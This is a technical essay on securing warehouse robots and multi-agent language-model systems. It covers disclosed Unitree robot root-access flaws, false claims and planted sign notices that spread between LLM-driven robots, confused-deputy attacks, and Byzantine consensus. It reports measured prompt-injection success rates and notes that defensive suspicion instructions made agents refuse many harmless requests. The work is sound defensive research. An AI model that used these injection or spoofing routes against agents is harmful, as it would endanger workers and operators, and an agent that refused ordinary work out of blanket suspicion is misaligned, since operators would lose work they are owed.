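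The hardest case is a stop command that fails its check, because it may be a forgery or may come from a supervisor whose certificate expired overnight and who has just seen a worker fall. If vehicle 4 refuses the command, the worker may be hurt, but if it accepts any stop command, a stranger can halt the warehouse. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams, had a similar weakness. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in, and the advisory listed no fix.

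The ground vehicles should accept an unverified stop but require a valid signature to restart. A false stop delays work, and an attacker close enough to jam the Wi-Fi could halt the vehicles anyway. But an attacker who has taken over a distant computer can't jam the Wi-Fi, so the vehicles should accept unverified stops only from inside the building. Each unverified stop should also alert the supervisor, since repeated false stops could close the warehouse for a day.

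The same rule would be dangerous for other machines. A drone that cuts its motors on an unverified command could fall on someone, so "stop" has to mean flying to its nearest landing area. The emergency buttons on the vehicles should act directly on the brakes, without a message or certificate.

### What went wrong in Unitree's robots

Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells some of the most affordable four-legged and humanoid robots. Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to gain root access (full administrative control of the robot's computer) to them.

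In September 2025, Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on Unitree robots. AHA!, the group that issued the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue, states in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that it affected every Go2, B2, G1 and H1 with the firmware current at the time. The robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the keys were built into the firmware and Makris had published them in July. Encrypting a message with those keys therefore did not prove who sent it. The researchers warned that one compromised robot could take over others within Bluetooth range without human help.

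They had first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address the flaw.

Two more weaknesses followed in February 2026. Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) describes how he and a colleague gained root access to a Go2 through DDS messages that required no authentication. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, reports that attackers could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates, apparently for all its current products. Nobody had yet publicly shown how to make a robot install an altered update.

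In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain root access on the G1 EDU, one over a nearby network and one that begins with Bluetooth. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots. The flaws affect firmware up to version 1.5.2, and it is not known whether other models have them.

INCIBE's CVE record for the Bluetooth route, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), says an attacker needs neither pairing nor credentials. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports more precisely that the robot accepted the first contact without pairing but required a secret key for later steps. Unitree's cloud service would supply that key to anyone with a Unitree account, because it never checked whether the account holder owned the robot.

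Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026. An attacker now needs an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier, so an owner whose key someone has already copied is protected only if the key is replaced. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware version that fixed the flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, is said to block the attack, but that Laflamme had not checked it.

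A researcher showed that one G1 robot could attack another, but he tested this with only two robots in one room, and the July fix blocks the version of the attack he demonstrated. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his warning that an intruder could disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg). Buyers should ask whether each robot has its own key, how they can replace that key, and whether collision protection still works after someone has taken over the main computer.

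### A valid signature on a false message

An intruder with root access to vehicle 4 can make its software sign "I have left aisle 7" while the vehicle is still there, and the signature will be valid. Even a security chip that never releases the key will sign whatever the compromised software gives it. ASD's ACSC notes that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity leave records that look legitimate, which delays detection.

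An honest agent can do the same damage, because it will also sign a claim based on a photographed shadow or a planted sign. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can manipulate information the model relies on may not need to break into a motor controller. Their survey of 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to August 2026 found that trust between agents was one of the less studied areas.

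Authentication can make a false message more persuasive. If the traffic agent's model receives "VERIFIED: aisle 7 clear", it may interpret "VERIFIED" as confirmation that the aisle is clear, although the software has checked only the sender. A better wording would be "The inspection agent reported at 10:00:00 that aisle 7 was clear; sender confirmed, aisle not checked."

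## Checking whether a message is true

A valid signature on the message "aisle 7 clear" doesn't show that the aisle is clear. A person could walk over and look, but a language model has only the text it receives, and it may accept a claim from a teammate that it would not act on if it came from a stranger.

### Why a teammate gets past the refusal

Suppose a visitor tells the task agent to send vehicle 4 through aisle 7, which is closed. The agent refuses, because visitors aren't allowed to give orders. The visitor then says that staff have reopened the aisle. The task agent passes this on as a status update, and the traffic agent sends vehicle 4 through.

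This is a form of the confused deputy problem, which could also let the task agent open the high-value store through the door agent. Hardy described the problem in a 1988 article, which recent work on AI agents, such as *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), still cites. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept its statistics. A user asked it to save debugging output under the name of another file in that directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the compiler overwrote it.

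Nobody in this story lied about who they were. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an employee logs in correctly and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent can read the personnel database but the employee can't, so the agent should refuse even though it knows who is asking.

Language models make the problem worse. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a request may reach an agent as a sentence in a document rather than as an explicit command, and whether the agent acts on it depends on wording and chance. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarise invoices, and an email it reads asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had allowed it only to read. The finance agent, whose credentials are valid, makes the payment.

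A permission check can stop both the salary request and the payment, but not the visitor's false claim about aisle 7, because the traffic agent is authorized to send a vehicle through an open aisle. The visitor gave the agent false information, and the agent acted on it within its authority.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes part of this to training, since developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) write in *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* that most multi-agent frameworks also let agents act on the messages they receive without any verification.

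### False claims in five robot tasks

Huang and colleagues measured how far false claims spread through teams of simulated robots. Each task had its own kinds of violation:

- six robot dogs patrol a warehouse and must stay in their zones
- three work in a hospital and must not film in protected places
- five escort a hazardous load and must keep formation
- six robot dogs and three drones patrol aisles and high shelves
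- eight match items with the robots that are to carry them, and must not misreport an item or hand it to the wrong robot

The robots used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o or Qwen3-235B. The first three tasks ran only in peer dialogue. The last two ran in two other arrangements: a plan followed by dialogue, and a planner with feedback.

An outside attacker could send messages to only one exposed robot, which had to pass the claim on. An inside attacker controlled one robot and could send messages in its name. Neither could alter the models, the controllers, the network software or the central planner.

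Even with safety rules in the robots' instructions, 92.9% of the outside attacker's attempts in peer dialogue led to endorsement, meaning that the exposed robot passed on the claim and at least one teammate accepted or used it. Activation, the share of endorsed claims for which a follow-up message led to an unsafe action or spread the claim further, was 100%. Uptake, the share of individual messages whose receiver believed, repeated or planned with the claim, was 57.5%.

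With a planner that takes feedback, endorsement fell to 30.4% and activation to 54.9%. Those robots were doing different tasks, however, so the arrangement may not explain the whole difference. The fairest comparison is between the two arrangements that shared tasks, and the researchers' action score is useful for making it. The score adds up the violations, giving more weight to severe ones and to those that a claim caused after passing through several robots, then divides the total by the number of possible violations. It can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage. The score averaged 0.61 for a plan followed by dialogue and 0.34 for a planner with feedback, across both shared tasks, all models, both attackers and both sets of instructions.

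The results also varied by task. Under a planner with feedback, the inside attacker's messages led robots to act or pass something on about nine times out of ten in the air and ground patrol, but only about four times out of ten in item matching, where robots had to inspect items and keep records. The paper's abstract gives much higher figures for these two arrangements, 97.8% and 88.3%, but each is for a single task, not an average.

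Insiders usually did more damage than outsiders. With safety rules in place, their average action score was 0.62, compared with 0.48 for outsiders, and they reached the full extent of the damage after about 22 rounds of messages instead of 39. In the air and ground patrol, however, with GPT-4o and a plan followed by dialogue, the insider caused no violations, while the outsider caused about six of a possible nine. A company that trusts its own robots' messages and screens only visitors could therefore still be vulnerable to a visitor who persuades one robot.

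No model was consistently the safest. Against an outside attacker, GPT-4o scored 0.27 in the warehouse patrol and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.90, where lower scores are safer. In the escort task, GPT-4o did worse, scoring 0.73 to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 0.33. All three models are older than those that companies now use. Newer models may resist attacks better, but the recent ones that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested didn't check one another's claims unprompted either.

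### What safety rules and a provenance check changed

The safety rules in Huang and colleagues' instructions helped individual robots. The rules raised the average score from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100 on a test of whether a robot's model respected the limits of its task. Scores for ordinary teamwork hardly changed.

The rules protected whole teams less well, lowering the average action score by about a quarter against outsiders and 30% against insiders. In the warehouse patrol, a team of six Qwen3 robots with the rules still averaged 5.6 of six possible violations after an outside attack. A rule against leaving the patrol zone does little if a robot believes a teammate's report that the zone has changed.

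The researchers therefore added a check on the messages, the Claim Provenance and Verification (CPV) Gate. It looks for evidence behind each claim, such as the result of a local inspection, and classifies the claim as verified, contradictory, unverified or in need of a local check. The gate delivers verified messages unchanged. It delivers the others with a warning that the claim doesn't prove, for example, that a job is finished or an area is clear.

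The gate was tested with Qwen3 on one task per arrangement, with three runs in each condition. The violation rate, the share of cases with at least one violation, fell from 70.0% to 36.6% on average.

| Arrangement and task | Attacker | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | Outside | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | Inside | 100% | 55.6% |
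| Plan, then dialogue, air and ground patrol | Outside | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Plan, then dialogue, air and ground patrol | Inside | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Planner with feedback, item matching | Outside | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Planner with feedback, item matching | Inside | 38.9% | 16.7% |

More than a third of cases still ended in a violation, most likely because the gate only adds a warning to the text the model reads. The model can still act on the claim.

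If the gate had blocked every message it couldn't verify, it would have stopped all 103 messages it examined in the item-matching runs, because it classed none of them as verified. The paper doesn't report how many true messages received a warning, so it's unknown how much the gate disrupts normal work.

### One robot reads a sign and another acts on it

A false claim can also affect a robot that never receives a message about it. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) used a simulated kitchen where robots called Alice, Bob and Charlie put food in a fridge. To try to get the robots to break a mug and an egg, the researchers added a false notice to one robot's observations, as if its camera had read a sign.

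The system normally makes one call to the language model, which receives all the robots' observations and returns an action for each robot. When only Alice's observations contained the notice, Bob carried out unwanted actions in all five runs. When only Bob's observations contained it, Alice never carried out unwanted actions. With three robots, a notice to Alice affected Bob and Charlie in three of five runs each, and a notice to Charlie affected neither Alice nor Bob.

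The researchers attribute this to the order of the robots in the prompt. They say the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reaches the notice in Bob's observations. But a model reads the whole prompt before it writes its first action, so this explanation can't be right as it stands. The researchers recommend putting robots that handle untrusted text at the end of the list. This takes no extra work, but nobody should rely on it until someone has explained why it works.

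The notice also made the wrong robot appear to be at fault. When Alice received it, she averaged 0.6 unwanted actions per run and Bob averaged 2.0, so a supervisor would probably have taken Bob out of service. The team still put all the food away in three of the five runs, and a monitor that checked only whether the job was done would have raised no alarm in those runs.

The researchers then gave each robot its own model call, containing only that robot's observations. In new runs with the notice in Alice's observations, Bob carried out unwanted actions in three of five runs with the shared call and in none with separate calls. Alice still followed the notice, so the team completed half of the unwanted actions, compared with 90% before.

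Five runs are too few to establish much. The same shared-call test affected Bob in all five runs earlier but in only three of five this time. Even if the notice got through to Bob in 45% of runs with separate calls, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that it wouldn't reach him in any of five runs.

The robots still shared a plan and a memory. In three of the five runs with separate calls, the shared planner put unwanted jobs on Bob's list, but he kept to his original task. The researchers then tried 12 variants of the notice and repeated the most successful one five times. The false claim entered the shared memory in all five runs, appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four and changed what he did in one, after he had finished his own work. For most of that time, Bob did the right things for a false reason, so nobody could have noticed the false reason by watching him.

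All these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models might behave differently. The researchers also inserted the notice directly as text. A real camera would misread some signs, so the rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in a real kitchen. But almost every unwanted action the model attempted succeeded, because the software that carried out its commands had no reason to block them.

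In the warehouse, the traffic agent chooses routes for all eight vehicles, so its model works like the shared call. If it received the full text of a sign in aisle 7, the sign might affect vehicles nowhere near it. Eight separate calls would take more computing power, and each would have less information about the other vehicles' routes. It is simpler to keep the text away from the traffic agent, so the inspection agent should send only fixed fields, such as "obstacle: yes, no or unknown". A sign could still cause the inspection agent to send a wrong value, but it couldn't give the traffic agent instructions.

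Fixed fields also let people read what the agents tell one another. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents exchange internal model states instead of text, an attacker with access to those states can disrupt the agents' work in ways that checking the visible text would miss.

### The price of general suspicion

Another defence is to make the agents themselves more suspicious. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this in an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, using five OpenAI models from 2024. An attacker sent malicious instructions to one agent, which might then pass them on in its own words.

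The researchers ran each combination of model and defence 36 times and measured robustness as the share of runs that didn't end in a simulated explosion. In a separate experiment, they measured cooperation as the share of odd but harmless instructions that an agent followed.

Two of the defences were safety instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. In the passive vaccine's memory, the agent had refused the message, and in the active vaccine's, it had also warned the other agents.

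| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented roughly half of the explosions but made agents refuse many harmless requests. In the most extreme case, active instructions prevented every explosion with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but reduced the share of harmless instructions its agents followed from 91.7% to 16.7%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same instructions even lowered robustness, from 86.1% to 66.7%.

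On average, vaccines did not reduce cooperation, but they weren't reliable for every model. With GPT-4o-mini, the laboratory exploded in half of the runs both with and without the passive vaccine. The attacks were also simple, and following odd instructions is only a rough measure of how well agents cooperate.

Huang and colleagues' safety rules, by contrast, had almost no effect on ordinary teamwork. Their rules set limits for a particular task, such as staying in a patrol zone, whereas the laboratory's instructions were to be suspicious in general. They also tested routine collaboration rather than odd requests. Odd requests matter in a warehouse because emergencies produce them. "Stop charging and move every vehicle away from the east wall" sounds strange, but a supervisor may need to give that order when a battery starts to smoke.

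### Four checks on "aisle 7 clear"

Conventional software can check a claim before a model reads it, so the agents don't have to treat every message as suspect. Liu and colleagues write that a robot receiving a shared claim must establish who issued it, whether the sender had the authority to make it and whether independent evidence supports it. They also recommend that information carry a record of how fresh it is. The software can start with the check that uses the fewest resources and stop at the first failure.

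| Check | Example of a failure | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The task agent repeats something that it attributes to the inspection agent | Requests the original signed message |
| Authority | The energy agent reports that the aisle is clear | Rejects the claim and records it |
| Age | The message is new but the photograph is 20 seconds old | Requests a new photograph |
| Independent evidence | A laser scanner above the aisle detects an object | Keeps the aisle closed and alerts the supervisor |

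The source check has to trace each message to the original observation, because several agents may be repeating a report based on one photograph. Each message should therefore include a reference to the photograph or sensor reading it relies on.

The authority check depends on what kind of statement the message contains. Huang and colleagues point out that robots mix observations, suggestions, warnings and approvals in the same stream of text, so a model may treat a weak statement as an approval. A separate field can label the kind of statement. The inspection agent may report that it sees no pallet in aisle 7, but only the reservation system may approve a crossing.

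Authority can also end during a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends interrupting the agents immediately when this happens. If the supervisor withdraws drone 2 because its lens is dirty, the software should also cancel the drone's recent "clear" reports, and any vehicle waiting to enter because of one of those reports should keep waiting.

The age check must measure a report's age from when the drone takes the photograph. Otherwise an agent could make an old photograph look new by describing it again. If the limit is five seconds and the image model needs three, the report has two seconds left when the inspection agent sends it.

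Only the last check compares the claim with the actual conditions in the aisle. Liu and colleagues warn that even a perfect plan checker will approve a dangerous plan if someone has forged the information it relies on. The reservation system therefore needs evidence that doesn't pass through the inspection agent.

A small calculation shows how much a second source adds. Suppose aisle 7 is blocked on 5% of the occasions when a vehicle needs it. The inspection agent correctly reports 98% of clear aisles as clear, but also reports 4% of blocked aisles as clear. After one "clear" report, the probability that the aisle is blocked is

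P = (0.05 × 0.04) / (0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 470. Now add a laser scanner that misses 2% of blockages and gives a false alarm for 1% of clear aisles. If its errors are independent of the agent's, the probability falls to about 1 in 23,000 when both report a clear aisle. A second agent that looks at the same photograph with the same model may leave it at 1 in 470, and a vote among five such agents wouldn't help either.

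If an attacker has taken over the inspection agent and makes it report "clear" every time, its message provides no evidence. The laser scanner alone still reduces the probability to about 1 in 940.

### When the software rejects a true message

Every check will sometimes reject a true message. If the software requires both the inspection agent and the laser scanner to report a clear aisle, it will wrongly keep 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 3% of clear aisles closed. With 100 crossings a day, that means about three unnecessary detours of 40 seconds each, or two minutes of delay a day.

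Broken equipment is more disruptive. If the laser scanner fails, no "clear" message for aisle 7 can pass the last check, and the aisle stays closed until someone repairs the scanner. If all the scanners share a power supply, one blown fuse closes every aisle. Someone who wants to stop the warehouse could cover a scanner with tape instead of forging a message. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a runtime safeguard report the delay, the interventions and the effect on normal tasks together with the gain in safety.

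Not every claim needs all four checks. Suppose vehicle 4 loses three minutes if it enters a blocked aisle, stops in front of a pallet and has to reverse. A 40-second detour is worthwhile only if the probability of a blockage is above 40 / 180 ≈ 22%. After one "clear" report the probability is about 0.2%, so for pallets the first three checks are enough. Even if the report were worthless, the probability would be only 5%, and the vehicle should still go. When a person could be in the aisle, the possible loss is an injury, so no message should be enough to send a vehicle in without the reservation and the entrance sensors.

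The software should also accept messages that call for more caution more readily than others. If any authenticated device reports "person in aisle 7", the software should close the aisle immediately, even if the message fails the other checks. A false report would only force a detour, but rejecting a true one could kill someone. An attacker could exploit this by sending false warnings, so the supervisor should see which device sent each one and be able to block that device.

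Some messages are risky whether or not the software acts on them. "Someone has collapsed in the high-value store, open the door" may be true, and the person inside may be unable to use the exit, but the message may also come from a thief. Another agent's opinion would add little here. The software should immediately show the supervisor the message and a live picture from inside the store, and let the supervisor decide whether to open the door.

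## Reaching a joint decision when some agents are wrong

The checks on "aisle 7 clear" deal with one claim from one sender. A decision platform often has to combine several claims, as when its five agents must decide whether to close the east half of the warehouse after a drone reports damaged shelving. If one agent is faulty, the others still need to reach the same decision, and that decision should be right. More than 40 years ago, computer scientists worked out how to reach the same decision, but whether it is right depends on where the agents' errors come from.

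### Why three members can't cope with one liar

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around a city who communicate by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. A traitor may do anything, including sending different orders to different generals. A solution must ensure that when one general sends an order to the others, all the loyal recipients follow the same order, and that if the sender is loyal, they follow the order that was sent.

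With unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. Four members can tolerate one faulty member and seven can tolerate two, so the warehouse's five agents can tolerate only one faulty agent.

To see why three members aren't enough, suppose the inspection agent reports on aisle 7 to the traffic agent and the door agent, which then tell each other what they heard.

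| Message | Door agent is faulty | Inspection agent is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection agent to traffic agent | "Clear" | "Clear" |
| Inspection agent to door agent | "Clear" | "Blocked" |
| Door agent to traffic agent | "I was told 'blocked'" | "I was told 'blocked'" |

The traffic agent receives the same two messages whether the door agent or the inspection agent is faulty. If the door agent is faulty, the traffic agent has to follow the honest inspection agent and act on "clear", so it must also act on "clear" if the inspection agent is faulty. The door agent likewise can't rule out that the traffic agent is lying, so it acts on the "blocked" it heard from the inspection agent. The two honest agents therefore disagree when the inspection agent is faulty.

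Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. The inspection agent sends its report to the other three, each of them forwards what it received to the other two, and each acts on the majority. If the door agent lies, the traffic agent still has two true copies and one false one. If the inspection agent sends conflicting reports, the three receivers still end up with the same set of reports, so they reach the same result. The agents treat a missing report as a preset default, which for an aisle should be "blocked".

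This takes many messages. With five agents, each report needs 4 + 12 = 16 messages, or 80 if all five agents report. Seven agents that must tolerate two faulty ones need 156 messages per report and 1,092 in total, although software can bundle them. Accepting rough agreement doesn't reduce the share of agents that must be reliable. Lamport and colleagues showed that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two-thirds of them to be loyal.

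### What signatures change

With signed messages, three members can tolerate one faulty member. The traffic agent and the door agent show each other the signed reports they received. If the inspection agent signed both a "clear" report and a "blocked" one, it must be faulty, and both receivers use the default. The method works for any number of faulty members, as long as nobody can forge an honest member's signature.

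Even when the honest members have the same reports, they will all make the same wrong decision if they decide by majority and three out of five reports are wrong.

Members must also be able to detect a missing message, which requires a maximum delivery time and synchronised clocks. If messages take up to 0.5 seconds and clocks differ by up to 0.1 seconds, members must allow 0.6 seconds for each step, or 1.2 seconds for the two steps needed to tolerate one faulty member. Without signatures, a broken link counts as a faulty member, so a group of five may be unable to tolerate one bad agent and one lost Wi-Fi connection together.

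The example warehouse probably doesn't need such a protocol. Its reservation system runs on a single server, so everyone reads the same record of who has the aisle. The protocol would be worth using if vehicles had to coordinate without a server, or if the operator wanted to keep working after an intruder took over the server.

### Robots that average their estimates

Robots sometimes have to agree on a number, such as the position of a fallen pallet. In a simple method, each robot repeatedly averages its estimate with its neighbours' until all the estimates match. But if one robot keeps sending the same value and ignores the others, they all end up at its value, as *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) explains.

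A filter called W-MSR prevents this. Each robot discards up to F values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to F below it, starting with the lowest, where F is the number of faulty neighbours it must tolerate. It then averages the rest with its own value.

Suppose vehicle 4 estimates that the pallet lies 12.0 m from the aisle entrance, and its neighbours send 11.8, 12.1, 12.3 and a false 40.0. The plain average is 17.6 m. With F = 1, the vehicle discards 40.0 and 11.8 and averages the rest to get 12.1 m. An attacker could get 12.2 past the filter, but this would do little harm. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), the final value stays between the lowest and highest starting values of the honest robots if the network has enough links. This bound doesn't help if all the honest robots have misjudged the position in the same direction.

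A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that a (2F + 1)-robust network has enough links for the filter to work if each honest robot has at most F faulty neighbours.

A network with many links can still fail to reach agreement. Suppose a warehouse has four vehicles in the west and four in the east. Each vehicle is linked to every other vehicle in its own half and to one in the other half. The western vehicles estimate 10 m and the eastern ones 14 m. With F = 1, every vehicle receives one value that differs from its own and discards it, so the two halves never agree, even though no vehicle is faulty. This network looks reliable by the usual measure, because at least four vehicles would have to be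 lost to split it in two.

If all eight vehicles are in contact with one another, the smaller of any two separate groups has at most four members, and each member has at least four neighbours outside the group. The network is therefore 4-robust, which is enough for one faulty vehicle. The guarantee for two faulty vehicles requires a 5-robust network, and therefore at least nine vehicles.

*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) notes that this condition is difficult to check while robots move. A computer can quickly check the 3,025 pairs of non-overlapping groups that eight vehicles form, but thirty vehicles form about 100 trillion pairs. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes needing more links as the trade-off for a filter that is simple to compute.

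The filter also works only for quantities that robots can sensibly average, so it cannot settle a choice between two options, such as whether to open the store or keep it locked.

### Language models that negotiate a number

The classical results assume that honest members follow a fixed procedure, but language models that negotiate in text often fail to agree even when none of them is faulty. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents different starting numbers between 0 and 50. The agents had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers and had no reason to prefer one over another.

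Without any attackers, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse. A mere warning that malicious agents might be present cut the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added real attackers, groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number.

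In a warehouse, running out of time is the better failure as long as the default is safe. The aisle stays closed and vehicles take a detour. Running out of time is worse when the agents are negotiating where to send vehicles during a fire.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), Anand and Pappas combined language models with the classical filter. Fifteen honest agents running on a small Llama model also had to agree on a number, while attackers tried to prevent agreement. In theory, a group with two attackers needs only seven members in total, but the agents agreed in only one of ten runs in one set. When software removed the highest and lowest proposals before the models read them, the agents agreed in all ten. The filter also helped without attackers, raising agreement from 60% to 100% in another set of ten runs.

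The attackers always pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter is designed to remove values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer attacker could stay within the range of the honest agents' values. Both studies used fairly small models, and stronger ones may negotiate better. But if agents only need a common number, conventional software can take the median in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to let them negotiate.

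### Six "Byzantine" agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) seems to overturn the classical limit of two faulty agents out of seven. It reports correct group answers with six faulty agents out of seven. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence score. Agents adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher than their own, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

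In the most successful version, a separate program estimates each agent's confidence from the model's internal states. When all seven agents could communicate, the share with the right answer rose from 14.3% (one in seven) to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. In a version that asked the models how confident they were, the share rose from 70% to 90% in mathematics, but only from 25.7% to 30% on the safety questions.

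The six "Byzantine" agents, however, ran on a weaker model and tried to answer correctly; they weren't attackers. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong. The method is therefore useful for finding the most capable agent in a group, but the results don't show that it can withstand an agent that lies.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the version with self-reported confidence on a group of four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 common-sense questions, with all agents in contact, accuracy fell from 69.0% before the exchange to 14.3% after it.

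In their alternative, each agent scores the answers it receives, ignores the senders' own scores and discards some of the answers it rates below its own. Accuracy stayed at 69.5%, so the exchange neither helped nor hurt. The method takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds. Five agents and two rounds need 25 calls, and the decision takes ten seconds if each call takes two seconds and the agents work in parallel.

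An agent that scores the answers it receives can also make the same mistakes as the senders. If all five agents mistake the same shadow for empty floor, each will rate the others' wrong answers highly.

### Five votes on one photograph

None of these methods can correct a false report. Lamport and colleagues noted that if an input device is faulty, their solution guarantees only that every processor uses the same value. They recommended using several input devices for important values.

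A vote seems to offer protection against individual mistakes. Suppose five agents judge whether aisle 7 is clear, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

P = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

so the vote is more than ten times as reliable as one agent.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors have a shared cause that misleads all five, such as glare on the drone's lens. This happens in 5% of cases, and the vote is then always wrong. In the other 95%, each agent is wrong with a probability of 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3%, which gives a wrong majority about 0.13% of the time. The total is

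P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 5.1%

Each agent is as accurate as before, but the group makes six times as many mistakes. Adding agents hardly reduces the group's error rate with the shared cause, which is still 5.0% with nine agents, whereas the rate with independent errors falls to about 0.09%.

### How much models' errors overlap

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

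Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Buying the best model from each of five suppliers may therefore give less variety than it seems to.

These figures show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They don't apply directly to the voting example, where the only answers are "clear" and "blocked" and two wrong agents therefore always agree. An operator needs to know how often both agents are wrong at once, and has to measure that on its own photographs.

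*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting offers no way to identify which one. Adding weaker models for variety can therefore make the result worse.

Asking one model the same question several times is not a reliable check either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected by putting each question to a model 50 times. On difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall. The models are from 2025,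 so the error rates are probably out of date, but newer models can also repeat the same mistake consistently.

### When discussion makes the group worse

Agents that discuss a question before voting can lose any independence they had through the conformity bias that Reid and colleagues describe. In Lee and colleagues' test of the confidence method, the four strong agents answered 85% of the common-sense questions correctly on their own and 17% after the exchange. The method includes an instruction to adopt more confident answers, so the drop doesn't show how readily the agents would have conformed without it.

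Agents in Zheng and colleagues' preliminary tests had more freedom because they could read their neighbours' answers and revise their own. One strong model and six weak ones judged safety questions in a star-shaped network, where every message passes through the centre. Average accuracy rose from 34.3% to 94.3% when the strong model was in the centre, but only from 22.9% to 34.3% when a weak model was there. With self-reported confidence scores and a weak model in the centre, accuracy fell from 17.1% to 4.3%. Discussion spread the views of the best-connected agent, whether or not it was the most capable. The tests used only ten questions, but the differences in accuracy are large.

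Conformity is useful when a group only needs a common answer. Anand and Pappas instructed their honest agents to move towards the bulk of the proposals, which makes sense for choosing a meeting point. But when agents judge a fact, such as whether an aisle is clear, the platform should collect every agent's verdict and evidence before any agent sees another's. It should keep these first verdicts even if the agents later change them, so that the supervisor can see whether a unanimous result began as a three-to-two split.

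### What a human approver can add

None of the experiments above included the human approver that ASD's ACSC recommends for high-stakes actions, but the voting example shows what limits an approver's usefulness.

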